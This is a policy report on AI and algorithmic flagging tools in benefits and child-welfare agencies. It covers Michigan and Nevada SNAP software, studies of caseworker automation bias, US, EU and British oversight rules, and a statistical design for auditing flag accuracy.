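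*Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), a letter and records request from the civil liberties group ACLU of Michigan, asks for much of this information. It also asks for any examples of false or fabricated output, for error rates among applicants with limited English or incomplete documents, and whether the department obtained the federal approval required for machine-learning tools in SNAP. The letter argues that the new law encourages states to refuse doubtful cases because it penalises wrongful payments but not wrongful refusals. Nearly four months later, according to Blake, officials had still not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case incorrectly.

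In its defence, the department says an eligibility specialist, its term for a caseworker, remains responsible for every decision. This is a real difference from MiDAS, where a false positive became an accusation before anyone checked it. The protection this gives depends on what the specialist can see. The ACLU of Michigan asks whether staff can view the tool's reasoning or only its output, and what training they receive. If MiCARA showed only that a household's income looked wrong, the specialist would have to search the file for the reason or accept the flag without knowing the reason.

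Applicants may not know that AI was involved. The department tells them that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes".

### Nevada's risk scores

Nevada checks people who already receive SNAP. Each month, its software scores the state's benefit decisions for risk, and staff first review those that are most likely to contain errors and involve the most money. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will pay $19M more for SNAP this year* (2026) reports that officials approved a $2.1 million contract in January for this tool and another that tracks recipients' income and working hours. According to Blake, the risk-scoring tool alone costs about $1 million.

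The main figure on the tool's results comes from its vendor, SAS, which announced that Nevada caseworkers had identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. If caseworkers confirmed each overpayment, this figure is firmer than Michigan's "potential" errors. But SAS doesn't say how many cases were flagged, checked or wrongly flagged, so the tool's precision is unknown. SAS also predicts that the model will become more precise as it receives more data. Nevada could verify this only by measuring precision now and again later.

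SAS mentions no underpayments, although they raise the error rate just as much as overpayments do. Wisconsin's tool led staff to correct about $300,000 in underpayments and $400,000 in overpayments. If Nevada's staff are finding only overpayments, they may be missing families who should get more.

A food bank official estimates that Nevadans receive about $1 billion a year in SNAP benefits, so the state needs to remove about $183,000 of errors a month to lower its error rate from 6.22 to 6 percent. The $130,000 a month in overpayments that SAS reports would close about 70 percent of that gap if they were all real and would otherwise have continued. A $1 million tool would save the state far more than its price if it helped avoid a $44 million bill, even if most of its flags were wrong and some of those false flags harmed people.

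Kelly Cantrelle, the state official in charge of SNAP, was more cautious than the vendor. The tools had launched in March and April, and that summer she told The Nevada Independent, "We haven't seen the fruits of those labors yet." She expected the tools to affect the error rate in the following months. Her comment and SAS's account can both be true, since staff can find overpayments well before the official rate changes.

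Nevada's error rate will not show whether the tool works. The state's yearly sample contains about 1,900 cases, and 0.22 percent of the benefits in it equals the full monthly payments of about four average households. Chance alone could move the state across the threshold. Nevada also began requiring proof of housing costs in June 2025, added interviews and moved supervisors' reviews ahead of approval, and any of these changes could lower the rate. A random comparison group like DWP's would show how much the scores themselves help.

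Nevada says the system has not caused any wrongful denials or delayed any benefits. The state may be right, particularly if staff confirm each error before they act, but it has not published a check that would show this, and a lack of complaints or appeals would be weak evidence. The claim also omits wrongly reduced payments, which are a likely harm because the software scores people already on SNAP. A caseworker who accepts a false flag may reduce a family's payment without denying the claim. The state could have separate reviewers re-decide the flagged cases in which staff cut or ended a benefit.

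Other states are buying similar software before such checks exist. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the SAS product, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), an interview with Rebecca Plevin, who investigated the tools for Proof News, calls the systems untested.

### What caseworkers say about similar tools

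There appear to be no published accounts from caseworkers who use the Michigan or Nevada tools, but Thorn and colleagues interviewed staff about older, rule-based tools. Staff in Wisconsin found theirs intuitive and useful for training. Many offices there have a second person review every case a new caseworker handles until at least 85 percent are free of errors.

Staff in Virginia were more critical. Their tool scans a case for problems such as a new job with no change in income. Before issuing benefits, a caseworker must resolve every alert by either correcting the case or marking the alert "inapplicable" and explaining why. Some staff type only "N/A" or "X" as the explanation because other clients are waiting. The tool also checks cases that do not need it, including one that a caseworker was closing because the client had died.

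Frontline caseworkers had not tested the tool before its launch, and some of those interviewed thought involving them would have revealed the problems sooner. An "N/A" entry looks the same whether it was a sensible response to a false alert or a mistaken response to a correct one. Virginia's supervisors can see which alerts staff dismissed and what they wrote, but seldom look.

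## How caseworkers respond when a flag is wrong

Agencies in Michigan, Britain and New Zealand defend their tools by saying that a person makes the final decision. This protects claimants only if that person recognizes and overrules wrong flags. Few studies can test whether caseworkers do this, because agencies rarely record which flags were wrong. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors, and from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania.

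### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Screeners at Allegheny County's hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores most calls from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will be taken from home or reported again. If the risk of removal is high enough, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

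Some of the scores were then corrupted because database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's history that should have had other values. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but a few were far off, and some calls were wrongly given the mandatory label or wrongly left without it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners had decided. Their data cover 11,802 referrals on which screeners had a choice.

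Screeners referred 66 percent of all calls labelled mandatory for investigation, but only 57 percent of those labelled by mistake. They overruled the other 43 percent of the mistaken labels, even though each refusal needed approval. The 66 percent includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled calls is wider than nine points. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, for example, screeners would have referred 69 percent of the correctly labelled calls.

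More than half of the wrong labels were followed by an investigation. Some of those families would have been investigated anyway, since screeners sent about 45 percent of all calls for investigation and a wrongly labelled family could still have a fairly high true score. The study has no comparison group of similar calls without the label, so it cannot show how many investigations the label caused.

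Screeners did better when a score was too low. Among calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Visits to the families supported these decisions, as social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. When a score was too high, screeners showed no such clear pattern except among the highest scores.

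Screeners may not have known that any score was wrong. They heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had learned the job before the software existed. A screener who read about several earlier investigations could act on them without noticing that the score didn't reflect them. The software showed no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the data behind each score might have exposed the fault or discouraged screeners from opening the original records.

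In this study, a "true" score is the one the model would have given with correct data. That score can still be wrong for a family, so the results are better evidence of how well staff made up for a data fault than of whether they made the right decision.

### Why benefits work may be different

A false positive in benefits work is like a score that is too high, and Allegheny's screeners handled those errors less well than scores that were too low. The screeners were also used to turning calls down, because the county could investigate fewer than half of them. A benefits caseworker has no such limit and could act on every flag.

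The independent evidence was also unusually good. By contrast, a caseworker who checks the flag on the injured warehouse worker against her tax record finds only the same out-of-date entry that triggered the flag.

The two jobs also differ in that hotline screeners predict what will happen to a child, while most benefit flags concern something that is already true or false, such as whether a claimant has a job. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks with a knowable answer, such as flying a plane or diagnosing a patient. They add that research on the opposite tendency, ignoring a tool after seeing it make mistakes, has mostly focused on forecasting. Benefits caseworkers may therefore be more prone to automation bias than the screeners were.

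Even within child welfare, staff respond to scores very differently. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly given some teams access to a risk score. The researchers found only two decisions that a team changed because of a high score. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and discounted those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their own view, they tended to explain it away, saying that the software put too much weight on old records and had no information about the context.

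That habit protects families from wrong scores but also stops correct ones from helping. The transcripts do not show which scores were right, so we cannot tell whether the teams gained or lost from the habit. Scepticism was reasonable, since even a child with the top score of 20 had only a 35 percent chance of being removed from home within two years.

Two larger trials found that scores can improve decisions on average. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised 4,681 cases and found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 percent. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk and changed little for the rest, and their cases had fewer later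 reports of maltreatment. Because these averages combine cases with right and wrong scores, a tool can help overall while its errors still harm some families.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Staff may also accept some wrong flags more readily than others because of selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that fits a stereotype and ignore advice that does not. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc urge researchers to take such biases seriously when governments use algorithms. Their three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, tested for both selective adherence and automation bias.

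Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed stereotyped advice more? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

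The 904 participants in the experiment were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

All three tests for automation bias found that participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. Participants could still have deferred too much to both. A caseworker who accepts a wrong flag harms the claimant just as much even if she would have believed a colleague as easily.

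Selective adherence did not replicate among the civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran that experiment soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but untested. Civil servants may also differ from the public for other reasons, or may take more care in a survey than when they have a full queue of cases.

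In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff followed the tool more readily for Black families. After the tool came into use, investigations of calls that should have been labelled mandatory rose for both Black and White children, and slightly more for White children.

If selective adherence occurs in a benefits office, testing the software alone will not detect it. Suppose a tool raises 100 false flags on each of two ethnic groups of equal size, so it treats them equally by Amsterdam's measure. If caseworkers accept 20 of these flags for one group and 30 for the other, the second group receives 50% more wrong decisions.

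Staff can filter advice through their professional judgement in a similar way. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch police officers with a mock crime-prediction system and found that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. Ugale warns that fraud examiners likewise tend to favour familiar fraud patterns. Staff who behave like this will reject wrong flags that surprise them but will seldom notice an error they would have made themselves.

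### Right and wrong advice on food benefits

The clearest test with people who do benefits work took place in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. One topic was whether a client can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment. The caseworkers worked for nonprofits that help people apply for benefits, and had about four years' experience on average.

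The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer the questions without help. The other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot beside each question. The researchers had set the chatbot's accuracy in advance, at ten levels from 53 to 100 percent, and specialists in SNAP errors had checked the answers.

Caseworkers who answered alone got 49 percent right. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73 percent right) scored 57 percent, and those with the most accurate (96 to 100 percent) scored 76 percent. To see what a single wrong suggestion did, the researchers looked at the 35 questions on which at least some participants had received one:

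| Questions | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong advice halved the share of correct answers. Caseworkers who saw it did slightly worse than if they had guessed among the four or five options per question. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, which most of them would have answered correctly without the advice, so knowing the rules gave them little protection. The figures for easy questions are rough because there were only four.

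These results give a break-even point, the accuracy above which advice helps. On the hard questions, correct advice added about 45 points and wrong advice took away 9, so a chatbot would help if it was right more than about 17 percent of the time. On the easy ones, correct advice added 10 points and wrong advice took away 45, so it would need to be right more than about 81 percent of the time. An agency could lose accuracy by adding mediocre advice to decisions its staff already make well.

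Caseworkers also rejected good advice, and on hard questions about a third of their answers were wrong even when the chatbot's suggestion was correct. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers' accuracy fell further behind the chatbot's as the chatbot's rose above about 80 percent, which they attribute to a lack of trust. The same caseworker could trust wrong advice too much and still doubt correct advice, because they could not tell which was which.

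Caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot were just as uninformative, with a correlation of only 0.04 between how accurate they thought it was and its actual accuracy. They said they followed about 70 percent of its suggestions. Some agreed with it more often than others, but the rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

This is a reason to be cautious about staff surveys such as the one in which 80 percent of Insight users called its flags accurate. The comparison is imperfect, because Insight's users had more time with the program and could check a flag against the text of the decision, while the Los Angeles participants were asked not to look anything up.

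The experiment also differs from real benefits work because its participants were nonprofit caseworkers, who advise clients on many programmes but do not decide claims. Only 4 percent said they were very familiar with the material, and government staff may know the rules better. More than a third of participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the analysis because real caseworkers are distracted too, and excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

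A chatbot's suggestion is also stronger than most flags because it gives an answer. It is more like ACC's label "suspend" than an Insight flag, which points the reader to a passage and leaves the conclusion to them. Wrong advice may have less effect when it comes from flags like Insight's, but no experiment here has measured that.

### A tool that staff liked and that made no measurable difference

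*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with unemployment claims in Colorado that compared what staff said with what they did. The experiment tested a language model that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers. For example, if a claimant says she quit over safety, the caseworker has to ask what the danger was and whether she reported it.

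Eight state caseworkers produced 788 drafts for past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. Members of the state's quality team then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

| | What caseworkers said | What the trial measured |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | All eight called the tool useful | Reviewers had no clear preference for drafts written with it |
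| Time | Half said it saved time | An average saving of four seconds, which could be chance |
| Editing | All eight said it was important to edit the drafts | They used 22% of drafts unedited and discarded 1% |

One opinion did match the results. Two caseworkers said the tool often helped them find topics they might have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with it. Staff may be better at reporting a specific kind of help than at judging a tool's overall value, though evidence from two people is very weak.

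Magesh and colleagues found no evidence that caseworkers relied too much or too little on the model's drafts. Reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones, so the editing was more than cosmetic. But the researchers did not plant any known errors in the drafts. A caseworker could improve the wording of five questions and not notice that a sixth, the most important, was missing. A stricter test would remove a key topic from some of the drafts and count how often caseworkers put it back.

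Caseworkers' enthusiasm for a tool may also fade. The Los Angeles experiment grew out of a real chatbot built by Nava, a public benefit corporation. The chatbot answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76 percent of a smaller open-ended set. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers tended to use it less as a 14-week live pilot went on. They may have distrusted the answers, learned them, or found the tool too slow.

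### Time pressure and experience

Staff rely more on software when they are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on diagnosis from tissue samples, found that time pressure increased the influence of AI advice on people's final judgements. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies with the same result, and others that found a similar effect when tasks were complex.

The caseworkers who volunteered for the Colorado trial were probably more careful than usual, because they had no backlog to clear. Reviewers preferred the questions these caseworkers wrote without AI in 56 percent of comparisons, and the questions the state had originally sent in 26 percent. The volunteers may also have been unusually skilled, or tried harder because researchers were watching. But if spare time helped, caseworkers with a full queue would edit less and miss more errors.

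Neither the Colorado nor the Los Angeles experiment varied workload or set targets, so it is still unknown how a quota affects the way staff treat wrong flags. The closest evidence is from Virginia, where some SNAP staff dismiss alerts without a real explanation when other clients are waiting. Under pressure, caseworkers seem to choose whichever response is quickest. For example, if accepting a flag takes one click and disputing it takes a phone call, they will tend to accept it.

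More experienced participants in *Stuck on Suggestions* relied less on the AI and may have neglected accurate advice as a result. In Los Angeles, years of experience were only weakly related to caseworkers' scores. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues), Nava's own account of that work, reports that accuracy improved particularly for newer staff. New staff have the most to gain from correct advice but are also the least able to spot an error.

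Caseworkers who learned the job with a tool may be less able to catch its wrong flags than those who learned before it arrived. Allegheny's screeners had learned to read a family's records without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the software arrived would do as well. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) adds to this concern, because people who repeatedly saw an algorithm's advice began to imitate it and could absorb its biases.

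### Having to justify a decision

*Computer Says No* (2021) describes earlier research which found that people who expect to answer for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and consider more information. It suggests that direct contact with the people affected could have a similar effect.

Many agencies require an extra step from staff who reject a flag but not from those who follow it. In Allegheny County, a screener needs approval to reject a mandatory label but not to follow it. At VA, caseworkers must give a reason for overriding a warning. These rules create a record of disagreement, but they also make agreeing easier than disagreeing. After Allegheny introduced its software, screeners investigated 71 percent of the calls that met the standard for the mandatory label, up from 58 percent of comparable calls before. The county introduced the score and the approval rule together,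 so the data can't be used to separate their effects.

Screeners overruled 43 percent of the wrong labels despite the rule. They could point to something in the call or the records that a supervisor could also see. A caseworker with only a vague doubt about a flag would find it harder to ask for an override. ACC in New Zealand makes disagreement harder still by using prepared wording to ask why the injury is not the cause. If caseworkers had to give a short reason whether they agreed or disagreed with a flag, agreeing would no longer be easier.

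### Evidence the software did not use

Access to other evidence may explain much of the difference between Allegheny County and Los Angeles. Allegheny County's screeners had the call and the correct records, while the Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory of the rules and a confident suggestion. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but the explanation is consistent with the case of the VA caseworker who apparently relied on a summary sheet and missed a blood pressure reading in the records.

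Evidence helps only if staff look at it. Gosciak and colleagues recommend showing the exact policy text beside a chatbot's answer, but they caution that checking it takes time and motivation. DWP instead hides its risk scores, so British caseworkers have only the evidence to judge by.

### False alarms and ignored alerts

Citing earlier studies, De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. When most flags are false, this can lead staff to miss real errors. At the invented agency, where 1,000 of the 5,000 flags are real errors, caseworkers who dismissed every flag would be right four times in five but would correct none of those errors.

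Sending fewer flags may help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, people who received advice on every case responded weakly to it and often failed to recognise when it was most useful. Those who received it only at selected times responded more strongly and made more accurate predictions. The system gave them advice when it estimated that the algorithm was more accurate than their first answer. An agency would need good data on both its flags and its staff to do the same.

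The Los Angeles caseworkers, by contrast, did not become warier of bad chatbots over 45 questions. The difference is probably whether people find out that the advice was wrong. An Insight user who checks a flag and finds a harmless sentence knows at once that the flag was false. A caseworker who stops a payment because of an out-of-date tax record may never learn of the mistake, especially if the claimant does not appeal. Staff may therefore grow tired of the false flags that are easiest to check while continuing to trust those that do the most harm.

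## How oversight can use accuracy tests and staff reports

Caseworkers often never learn that a flag was wrong, so an agency cannot rely on them alone to find its software's mistakes and has to test the flags as well. Rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain now call for some testing, but none clearly requires an agency to publish how often its flags are wrong in daily use.

### US federal agencies

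The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), gives federal agencies extra duties when they use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights or access to services. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims or detecting benefit fraud.

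An agency must test a high-impact tool before launch and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment. After launch, the agency must monitor the tool "where feasible" and let staff and the public send feedback "where appropriate". If a tool does not comply, the agency must stop using it. These duties do not include publishing an error rate.

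The memorandum also leaves out many tools that benefit agencies use. It binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover the software that Michigan and Nevada use for food benefits. Its definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it probably excludes VA's faulty payment calculator. It also exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the practices where it can.

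M-25-21 still appears to be in force. The Social Security Administration cites it on its AI web page as the basis for its AI strategy, and a list of OMB memoranda through late June 2026 shows no replacement. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds that, for language models that agencies buy, staff must have a way to report output that breaks OMB's principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

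### The EU AI Act and its delay

The EU AI Act treats software that evaluates eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. *Essential Services*, a European Commission page of examples, applies this to a tool that flags applications for possible fraud, even if a caseworker then takes over. The Commission includes such tools because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

The developer of a high-risk tool must state its accuracy in the instructions for use and monitor the tool after launch. The agency must assign trained staff with the authority to overrule the tool, and its design must help them stay aware of automation bias. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the instructions also go into a public database, so an accuracy figure should become public. But the Act does not specify which figure, so the developer of the invented tool from the start of this reference could truthfully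 declare 95 percent accuracy even though four in five of its flags are false.

The Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports if the caseworker must review the reports before deciding. A VA caseworker apparently relied on a summary sheet and missed a reading in the records, which is a reason to doubt that this condition would work. The Act also exempts some software that only improves work a person has already completed, and this might cover a tool like Insight.

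These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. Public authorities have longer to comply for tools already in use, unless the design changes significantly. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

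The amendment also weakened employers' duty to make sure that staff understand AI. They now only have to support staff in learning about it. But the amendment makes it easier to test for bias, because agencies that use high-risk tools may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to developers.

### Britain's records and data protection law

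Government policy, rather than law, requires British government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The template includes questions about the model's performance, but a department can withhold answers, as the Department for Work and Pensions did for its advances model.

Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, data protection safeguards apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". The agency must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The safeguards probably do not cover refusals of advances, because a caseworker decides every request that DWP's model refers. A claimant could argue that the referral is itself an automated decision, but DWP could reply that a day's delay is not significant.

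| Rules | Published error rate | Testing after launch | Consultation of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not required | Required "where feasible" | A way to send feedback "where appropriate" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | An accuracy figure, of the developer's choosing | Required | Not required |
| British transparency records | Requested, but departments can withhold it | Not required | Not required |
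| British data protection law | Not required | A review of the impact assessment when risks change | Not required |

### A monitoring design

An agency could satisfy all of these rules and still not know its flags' precision or recall. To find out, it could do the following:

1. Each quarter, draw a random sample of flagged cases for each type of flag, and a random sample of unflagged cases.
2. Hide the flags, mix the samples, and give them to reviewers who did not handle the cases. For risk flags, the reviewers need time to gather evidence, such as by calling an employer, because the file may contain only the record that triggered the flag.
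3. Report the precision of each flag type and the estimated number of problems it missed, both with a margin of error.
4. Log what the caseworker did about every flag, with a short reason for agreeing as well as for overriding.
5. Follow the sampled cases through any appeal, and contact some of the claimants who lost money and did not appeal.
6. Repeat the test after every change to the model, its prompt, the threshold or the rules behind a flag.

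The log and the blind review are most useful together. If a reviewer finds that a flag was false, the log shows whether the caseworker accepted it, and the reviewer's own verdict shows whether the final decision was right.

A second reviewer should check every unflagged claim that the first reviewer judges to be wrong. At the invented agency, about 1 percent of the 95,000 unflagged claims are wrong. If reviewers found all of these errors but also wrongly found fault with 2 percent of the sound claims, they would report errors in about 3 percent of unflagged claims, and the tool would seem to miss almost three times as many errors as it does.

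### How many cases to check

For a random sample of n flags, the margin of error on precision p is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If an agency expects precision near 85 percent and wants to measure it to within 5 points, it needs 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05², or about 196 flagged cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many. An agency that can't estimate precision beforehand can plan for 385 cases for the same 5-point margin, because the margin is widest when half the flags are correct.

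These numbers apply to each type of flag. For a program like Insight, with roughly 30 checks, reviewing 196 cases per check would mean 5,880 reviews. The agency could instead start with 49 cases per check, or 1,470 in all, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, and then review more cases for the checks that look weak.

Measuring misses takes far larger samples because they are rare. If the invented agency reviewed 196 unflagged claims, it would expect to find about two errors, and it would have a 13 percent chance of finding none and concluding that the tool misses nothing. With 1,000 claims, it would typically find between 4 and 17 errors. Its estimate of the tool's recall would then range from about 38 to 71 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent.

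The margin of error for a recall estimate depends on how many missed errors the reviewers find, regardless of how many claims they read. To estimate recall to within about 5 points, the agency would need to find about 95 missed errors. At a rate of one error in every 95 unflagged claims, reviewers would have to read about 9,000 claims, about 46 times as many as they would need to estimate precision.

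Few agencies will do that every quarter, but they can combine samples from several quarters or reuse random reviews they already do for other purposes. They can also sample more heavily just below the threshold, where missed errors are probably more common, and weight the results to correct for it. A smaller sample can still set an upper limit on the error rate. If reviewers find no errors in 300 unflagged claims, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. Even then, the tool could have missed as many as 950 errors among 95,000 claims.

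Measuring reliance is also harder than measuring precision. A sample of 196 flags with 85 percent precision contains only about 29 false ones, so an estimate of how often caseworkers accept false flags could be off by 18 percentage points. An agency that wants a better estimate has to collect false flags over a longer period.

A department like VA, which updates its software every six to eight weeks, could retest after every change by running each new version on a set of cases that reviewers have already judged. Reviewers would not have to judge those cases again. If the department used fresh flags instead, they would have to judge about 900 from each version to have a four-in-five chance of noticing a fall in precision from 85 to 80 percent. The set of judged cases would need new ones as claims and rules change, and the developers should not see it, or they could tune the software to it.

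### Using what staff report

Random samples measure common faults well but can easily miss a fault that affects one claim in 5,000. A caseworker who handles that claim may spot it at once. Staff reports are therefore most useful as a list of suspected faults to check.

Each report should identify the case, the flag and the software version, and state what the caseworker thinks is wrong and what evidence she used. If three caseworkers report that a tool flags seasonal workers for income they did not have, a reviewer could pull 50 flags of the same type and find that 20 are false because the software averages pay over the year. The agency would then fix the rule, rerun it on those 50 cases, and search earlier decisions for claimants who lost money. It can search earlier decisions this way only if it has kept the old versions of its rules, which VA had not done for its calculator.

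The agency should also record who checked each report, whether the fault was real, what changed and when. It should tell the caseworker who filed the report what it found. SSA gave Insight's users several ways to send feedback, but the auditors' published accounts include no example of a complaint that led to a corrected flag.

Surveys can be tied to cases in the same way. An agency could show each caseworker ten flags she handled recently and ask which were right and how she knows, rather than asking whether the flags are accurate in general. Blind reviewers could judge the same flags, and comparing their answers with the caseworkers' would show which kinds of false flag staff recognise and which they believe. An agency would learn more from this than from an approval rate, which can be high because a tool saves typing or because nobody has told staff which flags were wrong.

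The number of complaints is no better as a measure, because it depends on how easily staff notice false flags and how willing they are to report them. Suppose one tool produces 4,000 false flags, and staff notice 10 percent of them and report 5 percent of those they notice, so the agency receives 20 complaints. Another tool produces 400 false flags that are easier to notice, and staff notice 80 percent of them and report 25 percent of those. The agency receives 80 complaints about the second tool, four times as many, even though it produces a tenth as many false flags.

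### Green's case against human oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee software. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty tools, because an agency can defend software that is too unreliable to run alone by adding a person to check it. When the software fails, managers and vendors can blame that person.

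Green would place the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a tool, the agency would have to justify using any algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that staff can oversee the tool as planned. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with approval.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, issued a memorandum on federal hiring that comes close to what Green describes. It advised that AI is generally not "a principal basis" for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning and adopts the result. Many hiring tools would then be exempt from the testing and monitoring that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that human oversight alone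 does not exempt a tool, and that the official's independent review supplies "the decision's own justification".

That explanation is reasonable if the review is independent. But an agency has to test whether officials think independently after seeing a recommendation, and the exemption removes the duty to do so. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Alder that agencies have often used similar reasoning to conclude that their tools are not high-impact. The same reasoning could exempt benefit flags, because M-25-21 applies the same standard to them. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that only two of nearly 450 AI uses at the US health department count as high-impact. Many of the rest may be minor office tools, so the number alone does not prove that the department has misclassified any.

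One reply to Green is that people catch some errors. Allegheny County's screeners overruled 43 percent of the calls wrongly labelled mandatory, and MiDAS showed what can happen when nobody has to agree with the system. This is a good argument against removing caseworkers, but Green does not propose that. He objects to treating their presence as proof of safety. The Los Angeles results support his objection, because the caseworkers did worse than guessing when the advice was wrong.

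Another reply is that people do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list other roles, such as treating the affected person with dignity and slowing a process down. A claimant may reasonably want to explain herself to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the software. An agency that keeps caseworkers for this reason should say so and should not count them as a safeguard against false flags.

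Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may fail and suggests designing oversight to account for that risk, for example by having several people decide together. The monitoring design above fits this approach because it checks the caseworkers as well as the software.

Green's own proposal also has a drawback, because caseworkers without software make biased and mistaken decisions too, and a long approval process would let these continue. The agency could shorten the delay by testing the tool on real claims with the flags hidden from staff, as Amsterdam could have done. This test would not show whether staff can overrule a false flag, so the agency would still need a small trial in which they see the flags.

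Human oversight also needs enough staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after budget cuts. He was discussing IT work, where he would instead restrict what the software can do. A benefits agency with the same shortage might still formally require caseworkers to review flags but give them only a minute for each. At the invented agency, spending half an hour on each of the 5,000 flags would take 2,500 hours, roughly one and a half full-time jobs. A task force leader, in a statement from the National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits*, warned SSA not to cut staff on the assumption that AI can fill the gap before safeguards are in place.

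### When to pause a tool

M-25-21 requires agencies to have a plan for stopping high-impact AI that performs badly, but it does not define bad performance. The EU AI Act will require agencies to suspend a high-risk tool if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither sets a minimum precision, and no single minimum would suit both issue flags and risk flags.

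Each agency should therefore set its own limits before launch, when it has less to lose by being strict. It also needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose at least 80 percent of flags must be correct, and reviewers find that 150 of 196 were. That is about 77 percent, but the true figure could be between 71 and 82 percent. If the flag stops payments, the agency should pause it while checking more cases. If the flag only points to a possible error in a draft, it can keep running during those checks.

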